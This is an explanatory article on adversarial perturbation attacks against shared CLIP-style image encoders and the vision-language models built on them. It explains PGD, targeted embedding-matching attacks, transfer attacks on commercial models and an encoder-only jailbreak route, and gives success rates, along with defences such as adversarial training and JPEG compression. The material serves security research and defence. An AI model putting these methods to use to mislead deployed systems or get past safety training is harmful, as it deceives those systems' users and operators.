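# Attacks on shared CLIP-style image encoders and the training of robust ones

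## How one image encoder comes to serve many systems, and how it is attacked

An image encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a vector, a list of numbers that other software can compare, search or pass to another model. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known method for training one. It trains an image encoder together with a text encoder so that an image and a matching caption get similar vectors, or embeddings. Encoders of this kind are now part of image classifiers, image search systems and vision-language models (language models that can answer questions about an image).

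These encoders are easy to mislead. Changing a photo's pixels by amounts too small to notice can push its embedding far from where it belongs, and everything downstream then uses the wrong embedding. Because many systems share the same few encoders, an image altered to attack one encoder may mislead every system that uses it. Sharing also helps defenders, since an encoder whose output barely moves under such changes can protect every system that adopts it.

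### How CLIP learns from captions

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images and their accompanying text, collected from the internet. They first tried training a model to predict each caption word by word, but this was slow. Training it to match each image with its caption in a batch was far more efficient, so they used this method for CLIP.

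Each training batch contains N image-caption pairs. The image encoder turns the images into N embeddings, and the text encoder does the same for the captions. Comparing every image with every caption gives N × N similarity scores, N for true pairs and N² − N for mismatches. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the scores of true pairs and lower those of mismatches. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

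The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, and their lengths do not matter. If s<sub>ij</sub> is the cosine similarity of image i and caption j, the loss that training minimises is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{ik}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{ki}/\tau}}\right]$$

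The left-hand fraction is the probability of picking the correct caption for image i from all captions in the batch, and the right-hand fraction is the probability of picking the correct image for caption i. The temperature τ, which is learned during training, controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect these probabilities. SigLIP, a later CLIP-style encoder from Google, instead uses a loss that treats each image-caption pair as a separate match-or-mismatch decision.

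### Zero-shot classification, with a worked example

CLIP can classify images into any list of classes a user writes, even though its training uses no fixed list. The user puts each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a cat." and computes the sentence's text embedding. The predicted class is the one whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on the dataset being classified. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 object classes, Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% zero-shot accuracy, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet examples.

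Using the sentence "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare class name raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points. A bare class name can be ambiguous. For example, "crane" could mean a bird or a machine, and ImageNet contains both.

As a simplified example, suppose a photo of a cat has the image embedding (0.7, 0.6, 0.2). An attacker alters the photo slightly, and its embedding changes to (0.6, 0.7, 0.2).

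| Text | Text embedding | Cosine with original image | Cosine with altered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A photo of a cat." | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.975 | 0.954 |
| "A photo of a dog." | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.954 | 0.975 |
| "A photo of a truck." | (0, 0, 1) | 0.212 | 0.212 |

The top-left cosine is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.92, divided by the product of their lengths, 0.943 × 1, which gives 0.975. The original image is classified as a cat and the altered one as a dog, although their embeddings are less than nine degrees apart.

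The temperature, τ, magnifies the effect of the attack. CLIP divides the similarities by τ before converting them into probabilities, which multiplies them by 1/τ, and Radford and colleagues capped that multiplier at 100. At the cap, the gap of 0.021 between "cat" and "dog" becomes a probability of about 89% for "cat" before the attack and about 89% for "dog" after it. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers rather than three, so an attacker has many more directions in which to push them.

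### Attaching a language model

Most CLIP-style encoders in use are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and compute one vector, called a patch token, for each patch. They also compute a class token, a single vector that summarizes the whole image. CLIP's most widely reused encoder, ViT-L/14, is a large vision transformer with patches of 14 × 14 pixels. An image of 224 × 224 pixels gives 16 × 16 = 256 patches, so with the class token the encoder outputs 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers each.

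Zero-shot classification uses only the class token, which a final layer maps into the space that images and text share. A vision-language model needs more detail than one vector can hold, so it usually takes the patch tokens. (For this reason an attack on the class token and an attack on the patch tokens can have quite different effects.)

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes LLaVA, an open vision-language model built from CLIP and the language model Vicuna. The connection between the two is about as simple as possible. LLaVA multiplies each patch token by a learned matrix W, which produces a vector of the same length as the language model's word vectors. The language model then processes the image as if it were extra words in front of the question. The first stage of training uses 595,000 image-caption pairs and changes only W. The second uses 158,000 examples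 of conversations, descriptions and reasoning about images, and changes both W and the language model. The encoder stays frozen throughout, meaning that its weights never change.

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces LLaVA-1.5, which replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network and uses the 336-pixel version of ViT-L/14. This encoder divides each image into 24 × 24 = 576 patches. Training LLaVA-1.5 took about a day on eight GPUs. In the variant that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes, the connector expands each patch token from 1,024 numbers to 5,120 to fit the language model.

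That low cost largely explains why so many systems share an encoder. Training CLIP's largest vision transformer took 12 days on 256 GPUs, and OpenAI released the weights for free, so reusing it was an easy choice for university groups and many companies.

OpenFlamingo is an open copy of Flamingo, a DeepMind vision-language model with unpublished weights. In *OpenFlamingo*, Gao, Awadalla and colleagues (2023) built five versions with different language models, all using a frozen CLIP ViT-L/14. Their connector compresses the patch tokens and feeds them into extra layers inside the language model. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo therefore use the same encoder, though they differ in language model, connector and training data. LLaVA-1.5 uses a slightly different version of the encoder, which had one more round of training at a higher resolution of 336 pixels.

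Another group of models shares EVA-CLIP, an encoder trained with an improved version of the CLIP recipe. *BLIP-2* (Li, Li et al., 2023) tried both CLIP's ViT-L/14 and a larger EVA-CLIP encoder, and got better results with EVA-CLIP. Its connector, the Q-Former, reduces the encoder's output to 32 vectors for the language model. *MiniGPT-4* (2023) reused BLIP-2's encoder and Q-Former and connected them to Vicuna with a single new layer. An image that disrupts EVA-CLIP's features therefore has a good chance of working against both models.

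### How far the sharing still holds in 2026

Academic work still relies on the 2023 arrangement. *OnceSelect* (2026), a method for choosing training data, used the frozen 336-pixel CLIP encoder in its LLaVA experiments. Much of the research on attacks and defences also uses this arrangement, so its results apply most directly to models of that design.

Most newer models no longer use OpenAI's CLIP. A common replacement is SigLIP 2, a family of encoders that *SigLIP 2* (2025) presents partly as components for vision-language models. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks pairings of an encoder with a language model by their average score on 11 benchmarks. Pairings with SigLIP 2 encoders rank fourth and fifth, with averages above 54, while CLIP's ViT-L/14 at 224 pixels ranks 36th, with 47.8.

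Developers now often keep training the encoder together with the language model, which reduces the sharing. Switching to a different popular encoder would not by itself do so. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most models still start from a pretrained encoder, but that developers have shifted from freezing it to updating it. Alibaba has changed its approach between versions of its Qwen models. It trained Qwen2.5-VL's encoder from scratch, according to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026). For Qwen3-VL, it started from the official, public SigLIP 2 weights and trained them further, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Anyone who downloads SigLIP 2 therefore has the encoder that Qwen3-VL's was trained from, but an attack computed on it may or may not work on Qwen3-VL.

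Some developers have stopped using a public encoder. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3's encoder from scratch along with the language model. Brown and colleagues also list 2026 models from Google's Gemma team and from Thinking Machines Lab that have no separate encoder and feed image patches directly into the language model.

Whether this becomes the norm depends on how much a pretrained encoder helps, and recent studies partly disagree about that. Brown and colleagues trained every design from scratch on the same data with equal total compute. An encoder trained jointly with the language model did as well as a pretrained one. Models without an encoder were worse at answering questions about images, even when the researchers enlarged the language model to make up for the missing parameters. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*,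 also found that encoder-free models lag, but predict that they catch up at around 10²² operations of training compute, roughly a thousandth of what a recent flagship model uses. Brown and colleagues still found a gap in their largest runs, which used nearly three times that much. However, the studies count compute differently, and Chen and colleagues measured how well models predict text rather than how many questions they answer correctly. Either result gives large developers a reason to stop relying on public encoders, since training an encoder jointly with the language model worked as well in Brown and colleagues' tests as pretraining one separately.

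The claim that one altered image can mislead many systems is strongest for models that use a frozen public encoder and weaker for models that have retrained theirs. If a model has a private encoder or none, an attacker has to rely on the image also working on a separately trained network.

### The perturbation budget and projected gradient descent

An attack needs a limit on how much it may change the image, since an attacker with no limit could swap in a different picture. Most work in this field limits how much each pixel value can change. Digital images store each pixel's colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A perturbation budget ε of 4/255 means every value may go up or down by at most 4 levels, or 1.6% of the range, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 116 to 124.

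This kind of limit, set on the ℓ∞ norm, restricts how much any single value can change, not the total change. The attacker may change all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image at once, and the attack works because so many tiny changes add up. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) defines an adversarial image for a classifier as one that stays within the limit around the original and is assigned a wrong class.

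The standard way to find such an image is projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from the original image, often with a little random noise inside the budget.
2. Run the image through the network and compute a loss. Against a classifier, this is usually the same loss that training minimises, so a higher loss means a worse prediction.
3. Compute the gradient, which shows for every pixel value whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss.
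4. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Pull any value that has left the budget back to its edge.
6. Repeat from step 2, typically between ten and a few hundred times.

In symbols, with x<sub>t</sub> for the image after t steps and Π for the pull back into the budget:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t))\big)$$

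With a budget of 4 levels and a step of 1, a pixel value of 120 can rise to 124 in four steps. A fifth step would take it to 125, but the projection returns it to 124.

The attacker can use any loss computable from the image. An untargeted attack raises the loss of the right answer to produce any wrong one, while a targeted attack lowers the loss of one particular wrong answer. The loss can also be a distance between embeddings, which requires no labels.

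### AutoAttack

PGD can fail because it is poorly set up, for example with a bad step size, too few steps or an unsuitable loss. The model then looks robust when it is not. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, is a fixed set of four attacks with nothing for the tester to tune.

Two of the four attacks are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that automatically shrinks its step size when progress stalls, and each uses a different loss. FAB searches for the smallest change that flips the predicted class. Square Attack changes random square areas of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack. It uses no gradients, and is included to catch defences that make gradients useless without making the model robust. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

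Even so, the resulting accuracy is an upper limit, because a better attack could lower it. AutoAttack is also designed for classifiers, so Schlarmann and colleagues built their own sequence of attacks for vision-language models that output text. They first run 100 steps of APGD against several correct captions or answers in turn. They then set aside the images on which the model fails and attack the rest again at higher numerical precision, which is slower but stronger.

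### Adversarial training

The main defence is to train on attacked images. Adversarial training looks for encoder weights φ that keep the loss low even on the worst image within the budget:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\phi, z, y_i)$$

Here x<sub>i</sub> is a training image, y<sub>i</sub> its label and z an altered version of x<sub>i</sub>. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. PGD attacks the current batch, the training step updates the weights to do better on those attacked images, and PGD then attacks the next batch using the new weights. Fresh attacks are necessary because images that caused errors with the old weights may not cause them with the new ones.

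This takes a lot of compute. With ten PGD steps, as Schlarmann and colleagues use, each update needs about eleven forward and backward passes instead of one. Most work on CLIP therefore uses adversarial fine-tuning, which starts from the pretrained encoder and trains it on attacked images for a comparatively short time. Robustness also tends to reduce accuracy on unaltered images. Much of the research on robust encoders concerns the choice of L, which determines what should stay stable under attack.

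### What the attacker can reach

PGD needs gradients, and gradients need the network's weights. How much of a system the attacker holds therefore decides which attacks are possible.

An attacker with full (white-box) access has all the system's weights and can compute gradients from its final output back to the pixels. Defenders should test under this condition, because a defence that works against such an attacker does not depend on secrecy.

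When systems share a public encoder, an attacker can have the encoder's weights without having the rest of any system. *Break the Visual Perception* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) calls this encoder-only access a grey-box setting. It divides a vision-language model into an encoder, a connector and a language model. With only the encoder's weights, the attacker can compute how pixels affect the patch tokens but not how the tokens affect the answer. The attacker therefore has to damage the tokens and rely on that damage to make the answer wrong. The attack does not depend on the user's question, and the same image can work on every model with that encoder. A company that builds on a public encoder is exposed to this attack even if it keeps everything else secret.

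An attacker with black-box access has none of the target's weights. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of attack for this case. In a query attack, the attacker sends the target many slightly different images and learns from its responses, which takes time and may look suspicious. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the altered image on a surrogate encoder, whose weights they have, and hopes it also works on the target. An attack on Qwen3-VL computed only on the public SigLIP 2 weights would be a transfer attack between closely related encoders.

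### How researchers measure the damage

For classification, clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specified attack and budget. A robust accuracy means little unless both are reported, because the same model can do well against ten steps of PGD at 1/255 and fail almost completely against AutoAttack at 4/255.

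The usual measure for captions is CIDEr, which compares the model's caption with several that people wrote for the same image, counting shared words and phrases of up to four words. Phrases that are rare across the dataset count for more, so matching "a red fire hydrant" raises the score more than matching "there is a". Scores can exceed 100, and good models score above that on COCO, a standard set of everyday photos. A low score means the caption shares little wording with the human ones, which usually but not always means it is wrong.

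VQA accuracy scores a model's answers to questions about images. Ten people answered each question in the VQAv2 dataset. A model's answer gets full credit if at least three of them gave exactly that answer, and partial credit if one or two did.

Schlarmann and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 with the original CLIP encoder. With full access and a budget of 4/255, their attacks cut its CIDEr score on COCO from 115.5 to 3.1 and its VQAv2 accuracy from 74.5% to zero. At half that budget, the CIDEr score was 4.0 and the accuracy 2.9%.

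## Perturbing an image so that its embedding matches a chosen target

Schlarmann and colleagues used the weights of the whole LLaVA-1.5 model to attack it, and aimed only to make its answers wrong. An attacker who has just the encoder can aim for a more specific result by picking any text and altering a photo until its embedding is close to the text's embedding. Systems that rely on the embedding then treat the photo as if it showed what the text describes.

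In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) call such a photo an adversarial illusion because people still see the original picture. The paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at the computer security conference USENIX Security 2024. It mainly studies ImageBind and AudioCLIP, which extend CLIP-style encoders to sound and, in ImageBind's case, thermal images.

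Let f be the image encoder, x the original image, y the target and g the encoder for the target's type of data, such as text. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ 1-\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,g(y)\big)$$

PGD finds the perturbation, this time by stepping in the direction that lowers the loss. Zhang and colleagues ran 7,500 steps per image. The same method works on a sound recording if f is the audio encoder.

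### Why this misleads tasks the attacker has never seen

A classifier, search engine or image generator built on one of these encoders receives only the embedding. If an altered photo of a cat had exactly the same embedding as the text "A photo of a dog.", these systems could not treat the two differently.

The match is never exact, but a near match is often enough. In ImageBind, an ordinary image has an average cosine similarity of only 0.29 (an angle of about 73 degrees) with its correct label and 0.09 (about 85 degrees) with a random wrong label, so correct labels are only slightly closer than wrong ones. With a budget of 16/255, the attack raises the image's similarity with its target to 0.96 (about 17 degrees). The target label is then certain to be the closest to the image if every other label is more than 34 degrees from the target, because no other label can be within 17 degrees of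 the image.

There is no such guarantee for tasks like generating an image, so those tasks have to be tested. The attacker can also use a type of target that the system does not accept as input. For example, an app that describes photos aloud for blind users may take no text, but an attacker can still alter a photo so that its embedding matches that of a chosen sentence.

### Results on ImageBind and AudioCLIP

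For zero-shot classification, Zhang and colleagues took 100 ImageNet images and gave each one a random target label. The attack succeeds on an image if the encoder ranks its target label first.

| Budget | ImageBind: success | ImageBind: cosine with target | AudioCLIP: success | AudioCLIP: cosine with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 0.09 | 1% | 0.07 |
| 1/255 | 93% | 0.57 | 90% | 0.36 |
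| 4/255 | 100% | 0.87 | 100% | 0.65 |
| 16/255 | 100% | 0.96 | 100% | 0.78 |

Changing each pixel value by one level was enough to fool both encoders on at least 90% of images. ImageBind ranked the correct label first for only 67% of the unaltered images, so it ranked the attacker's label first more often after the attack than it had ranked the correct label first before it.

The results for sound were similar. In an audio retrieval test, ImageBind matched an unaltered recording to its correct caption 13% of the time. After a small perturbation, it matched the recording to the attacker's caption 99% of the time. The attack worked even though ImageBind was never trained on pairs of sound and text and had learned to relate them only by relating each to images.

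*Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) describes adversarial hubs, which are inputs altered so that their embeddings are close to those of many unrelated queries. A spammer could use one to push a product into the results of many searches.

To test image generation, Zhang and colleagues passed ImageBind embeddings to BindDiffusion, a model that generates a picture from an embedding, and labeled the pictures with a separately trained classifier. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the classifier gave 64% of the pictures the attacker's label and none the original label. Without an attack, it gave only 42% the correct label, so the pictures matched the attacker's target more often than they matched ordinary input images. The classifier still gave 77% of the altered photos their original label, down from 85% before the attack, so the perturbation misled ImageBind but had little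 effect on the classifier.

The text generation test used PandaGPT, a language model that takes ImageBind embeddings as input. The researchers altered thermal images of street scenes to match the text "A criminal with a gun" and asked PandaGPT what was in them. GPT-4o classified about two thirds of the answers as describing something unsafe (the paper gives both 64% and 68%), compared with none for the original images.

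These figures may understate the threat. *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models* (2024) reports that its embedding attack, CrossFire, greatly outperforms the existing method. *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) describes an attack that gets around a model's safety training and also needs access only to the vision encoder.

### Transfer between encoders, and the test on Amazon's Titan

All of these attacks used the gradients of the encoder they targeted. Zhang and colleagues also computed illusions on surrogate encoders, and found that success depended on how closely the surrogate was related to the attacked encoder. Images computed on the vision transformer from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, fooled ImageBind every time and AudioCLIP 1% of the time. Images computed on OpenCLIP's ResNet-50, an older type of network, fooled ImageBind 0% of the time and AudioCLIP 88% of the time.

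Illusions transferred to ImageBind and AudioCLIP because their image encoders started from CLIP models, a vision transformer for ImageBind and a ResNet-50 for AudioCLIP. Attacking both OpenCLIP models at once produced images that fooled ImageBind 100% of the time and AudioCLIP 90%. However, the AudioCLIP in this test was only partly trained and still close to CLIP. Illusions did not transfer to the fully trained version, which supports the view that retraining an encoder weakens attacks computed on the public model it started from.

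Titan is an embedding model that Amazon offers only through a paid interface, so an attacker can send it images and read the embeddings but cannot compute gradients. Zhang and colleagues therefore used Square Attack, the gradient-free attack from AutoAttack. They reached the target label on 30% of 50 images when they started from the original images, and on 42% when they started from illusions computed on OpenCLIP. Starting from illusions took about 18,000 queries per image on average, which cost about $1.08 at Amazon's prices.

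The attack on Titan therefore works, but less than half the time and only with many queries. The benefit of starting from OpenCLIP illusions is less certain, since the difference between 30% and 42% is six images. Only 3% of those illusions succeeded against Titan before any queries.

### AttackVLM: matching another image or a text

Attacks that match a network's internal features are older than CLIP. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes how Sabour and colleagues altered images so that a classifier's hidden-layer activations resembled those for a different image.

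Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, applied this idea to vision-language models. Their attack, AttackVLM, starts from a target text c and uses one of two objectives:

$$\text{image to text: } \max_{\delta} f(x+\delta)^{\top} g(c) \qquad\qquad \text{image to image: } \max_{\delta} f(x+\delta)^{\top} f(h(c))$$

Here h(c) is a picture that the image generator Stable Diffusion makes from the text. The first objective is almost the same as the one Zhang and colleagues use. The second transferred better to other models, although it seems less direct.

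Matching the text directly worked far better than image matching on the surrogate, CLIP's ViT-B/32, but less well on MiniGPT-4. On the surrogate, with a budget of 8/255, text matching raised the similarity between image and target text from 0.14 to 0.57, while image matching raised it only to 0.30. Zhao and colleagues then showed the altered images to other models and measured how similar each model's answer was to the target text. For MiniGPT-4, this similarity was 0.417 without an attack, 0.443 with text matching and 0.522 with image matching.

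The researchers suggest that text matching overfits to the surrogate. Their figures are consistent with this, since even images that Stable Diffusion generated from the target text scored only 0.31 on ViT-B/32. A score of 0.57 probably reflects quirks of that encoder that others may not share. Text matching can still work very well when the attacker has the target encoder or a closely related one, as with ImageBind.

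Neither version had much effect on LLaVA. Image matching raised its similarity score from 0.388 to 0.400, and the score reached 0.542 only after the attacker also refined the image by querying LLaVA repeatedly.

Later tests suggest that a weak surrogate was part of the problem. Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, re-tested AttackVLM with a budget of 16/255. They counted an attack as successful when the model's captions for the altered and target images were similar enough to describe the same subject. With ViT-B/32 as the surrogate, AttackVLM succeeded for 11.3% of images on LLaVA-1.5 and 5.3% on GPT-4o. With a larger CLIP-style encoder, those rates rose to 46.3% and 39.7%. On Claude 3.5, the success rate was below 5% for every surrogate.

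Newer models have not shown the same resistance to newer attacks. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, August 2026) tested a successor attack that uses five surrogates at once. It succeeded on 75.6% of images for Claude Opus 5, 61.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 81.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Targeted matching therefore works against current commercial models even when the attacker has no access to their encoders, at least with a budget of 16/255, which is four times the 4/255 used in many tests of robust encoders.

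### How close the embedding has to come

How similar the embeddings must be depends on the task. In a query attack on ImageBind, Zhang and colleagues stopped as soon as classification failed. The attack fooled the classifier on 98% of images with an average similarity of only 0.26, slightly below that of an ordinary image and its correct label. However, none of the pictures generated from those embeddings received the target label. When the researchers continued to 100,000 queries per image, similarity rose to 0.37 and 38% of the generated pictures received the target label.

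Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025) measured this threshold in *Breaking the Illusion* by running the attack on ImageBind until the classifier first gave the generated picture the target label. The similarity at that point averaged 0.52, with a spread of 0.12. Success on zero-shot classification is therefore weak evidence that an attack would also control a generator.

### Whether a summary vector is enough for models that read patch tokens

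BindDiffusion and PandaGPT work from ImageBind's single summary embedding. LLaVA and many other vision-language models instead use the patch tokens, which an attack on the class token changes only as a side effect. *VEAttack* (2025) argues that this weakens the attack considerably.

The measured effect is smaller than that argument might suggest. *PA-Attack* (Mei, Wang et al., 2026) compared untargeted attacks, which push an image's features away from their original values. On LLaVA-1.5 with a budget of 4/255, attacking the class token cut the model's scores by an average of 54.5% across five benchmarks, while attacking the patch tokens cut them by 71.2%.

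For targeted attacks, the best evidence comes from removing one part of an attack at a time. The 2025 attack by Jia and colleagues matches both the summary vector and groups of patch tokens. Without the patch tokens, its success on GPT-4o fell from 81% to 76%, a difference of five images out of 100 that could be chance. The effect was clearer in the 2026 version, where dropping patch-token matching lowered average success across six commercial models from 85.5% to 69.2%, and by at least 12 points on every model. Matching the summary vector alone is therefore enough to mislead these models most of the time, but matching the patch tokens as well makes the attack clearly stronger.

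### What the countermeasures achieved

JPEG compression discards fine detail that people barely notice, including much of an adversarial perturbation. When Zhang and colleagues compressed the altered images before encoding them, the attack's success rate on zero-shot classification fell from 100% to 5% for ImageBind and to 27% for AudioCLIP.

The researchers then added an approximation of JPEG to the attack, so that PGD would produce perturbations that survive compression. Success on compressed images rose to 88% and 94%. However, the similarity between these images and their targets in ImageBind was only about 0.40, below the 0.52 at which generated pictures typically change label. Compression may therefore still partly protect an image generator, although the researchers tested these images only on classification.

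Another defence compares an image's embedding with those of blurred, flipped or otherwise slightly altered copies. In ImageBind, the average similarity was 0.88 for ordinary images and 0.37 for illusions, so the two were easy to tell apart. JPEG-resistant illusions averaged 0.78, and their range overlapped with that of ordinary images.

Akbarian and colleagues re-tested simple transformations against the original ImageBind illusions, which were not designed to survive them. After JPEG compression, none of the generated pictures received the attacker's label, but only 25% received the correct one, compared with 42% when there was no attack. Cleaning the image first with a generative model recovered more of the correct labels.

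Attacks built to transfer between encoders also survive compression much better. In the 2026 tests by Jia and colleagues, JPEG compression reduced average success on six commercial models only from 85.5% to 80.3%. Median filtering, which replaces each pixel value with the median of its neighbourhood, reduced it to 60.5%. A likely reason is that a perturbation that must work on several encoders cannot depend much on fine detail that affects only one of them.

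Zhang and colleagues also doubt that an encoder could be certified, meaning proved to keep its embedding nearly fixed under every change up to some size. They show one perturbation larger than 0.3 of the pixel range that leaves a picture recognisable, and one smaller than 0.3 that changes its content, so no single limit separates harmless changes from meaningful ones. This is a good argument against perfect protection, but it does not rule out an encoder that is robust to changes of 4/255 or even 16/255, because 0.3 is about 77/255, nearly five times the largest change allowed in most of their tests. They expected adversarial training to reduce accuracy significantly on downstream tasks, but did not test this.

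## Disrupting a vision-language model through its encoder alone

An attacker who only wants a model to fail can do so by pushing the photo's features away from their original values, without a target text or image. *VEAttack* describes a simple attack of this kind, also called VEAttack, that needs only the encoder.

### How VEAttack works

VEAttack lowers the cosine similarity between the patch tokens of the altered image and those of the original. If f(x)<sub>j</sub> is the token for patch j and the image has n patches, the attacker solves

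$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\cos\big(f(x+\delta)_j,\ f(x)_j\big)$$

PGD does this in 100 steps of 1/255 each. It has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because at the original image the similarity is at its maximum of 1, so the gradient is zero.

The formula contains no label or question, so the attacker can compute one altered image per photo and use it against captioning, question answering or any other task. An attack also needs much less compute when it leaves out the language model, as *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports for targeted attacks.

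### Whether the damage reaches the language model

The language model receives the patch tokens only after the connector has processed them, and in principle a connector could cancel the attacker's changes. *VEAttack* proves that this cannot happen if the connector is a single matrix W with no zero singular values, as in the original LLaVA. If ΔZ is the change in all the patch tokens together, the change in the language model's input is ΔZ W, and

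$$\|\Delta Z\,W\|_F \ \ge\ \sigma_{\min}(W)\,\|\Delta Z\|_F$$

The norm ‖·‖<sub>F</sub> measures the overall size of a change (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The smallest singular value, σ<sub>min</sub>(W), is the smallest factor by which W can scale any vector. It can be above zero because W turns 1,024 numbers into 4,096, so it need not map any nonzero vector to zero. The researchers measured a σ<sub>min</sub>(W) of about 0.597 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. By this formula, a change of size 100 in the patch tokens would reach the language model with a size of at least 59.7.

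However, LLaVA-1.5's two-layer connector also contains a non-linear function, GELU (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026). GELU turns all strongly negative inputs into values near zero, so two different inputs can produce almost the same output. The smallest singular value of one layer therefore gives no guarantee about the whole connector. OpenFlamingo's connector compresses the patch tokens, so it necessarily discards some changes. The proof therefore doesn't cover any of the three models in the paper's main tests (two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo), for which the evidence is experimental.

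The language model can also give the same answer even when its input changes. Mei and colleagues give the example of a question about the colour of a zebra. The language model can answer "black and white" from what it learned in training, however badly the attack has damaged the image features.

### Why it attacks patch tokens rather than the class token

A second proof in *VEAttack* concerns attacks on the class token, which affect the patch tokens only indirectly. It states that the resulting change in the patch tokens, relative to the change in the class token, is limited by the number of patches:

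$$\frac{\|\Delta Z\|_F}{\|\Delta z_{\mathrm{cls}}\|_2}\ \le\ \frac{3+\epsilon_V}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The term ε<sub>V</sub> is supposed to be much smaller than 1. CLIP's ViT-L/14 has 256 patches at a resolution of 224 pixels, so √n is 16 and the limit is about 0.19. An attack on the class token would then disturb the patch tokens less than a fifth as much as an equally large direct change to them.

The argument follows a change in the class token back through one attention layer and then forward to the patch tokens. It assumes that each token attends almost equally to all the others, with a weight of about 1/n for each. The change can reach a patch token through the class token, through the other patches or through that patch's own earlier value. Each route carries at most about 1/n of the change, so each patch token moves by at most about 3/n. The combined change across n patch tokens is then at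 most about √n × 3/n = 3/√n.

These assumptions are doubtful. The proof gets 3 from 2σ + σ² by taking σ, the norm of a weight matrix, to be close to 1. The researchers measured σ at 1.23, which gives 3.97 and raises the limit from 0.19 to 0.25. Real attention is also uneven. PA-Attack, a later and stronger attack by Mei and colleagues, gives more weight to the patches that the class token attends to most, which would be pointless if attention were equal. Finally, the proof compares equal changes in features, but real attackers work with equal pixel budgets, and the same budget can move the class token and the patch tokens by quite different amounts.

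In experiments on LLaVA-1.5-7B, patch tokens have a clear advantage, though a smaller one than the limit suggests. This table gives scores after attacks with a budget of 4/255. POPE is a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. It is scored by F1, which combines precision and recall.

| Tokens attacked | COCO captions (CIDEr) | VQAv2 accuracy | POPE (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
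| None | 115.5 | 74.5% | 84.5 |
| Class token only | 25.5 | 50.0% | 59.1 |
| Both | 10.5 | 42.0% | 46.0 |
| Patch tokens only | 7.1 | 38.4% | 42.8 |

Attacking the class token removes 78% of the caption score, compared with 94% for the patch tokens. Attacking both is slightly less effective than attacking the patch tokens alone. But matching both worked best in the targeted attacks by Jia and colleagues, perhaps because those attacks had to transfer to unknown encoders.

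Attacking patch tokens worked well even against zero-shot classification, which uses only the class token. Across 12 datasets, VEAttack's patch-token attack cut the average accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/32 from 58.8% to 7.3%, while an attack on the class token cut it to 12.3%. However, the two attacks used different losses, so the choice of token may not explain the difference.

### Captions suffer more than answers

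VEAttack does similar damage to captions from other models. At 4/255, OpenFlamingo's CIDEr score on COCO falls from 79.7 to 3.7, and LLaVA-1.5-13B's falls from 119.2 to 6.5. Even at 2/255, LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 10.8.

Attacks do less damage to question answering. LLaVA-1.5-7B keeps 38.4% accuracy on VQAv2 at 4/255, and Mei and colleagues found that it keeps 36.3% at 8/255. Doubling the budget makes so little difference that much of the remaining accuracy probably comes from guesses that don't depend on the image. Many of these questions have likely answers, as in the zebra example. *VEAttack* similarly suggests that models rely less on the image when answering questions than when captioning. Average attention from output tokens to image tokens was only slightly lower for VQA, at 0.08 compared with 0.10 for captioning. The difference in attention to the user's instructions was larger, at 0.47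 for VQA and 0.35 for captioning.

The paper also takes the low POPE scores as a sign that the attack makes models hallucinate more. F1 alone does not show this, because it also falls when a model misses objects that are in the image.

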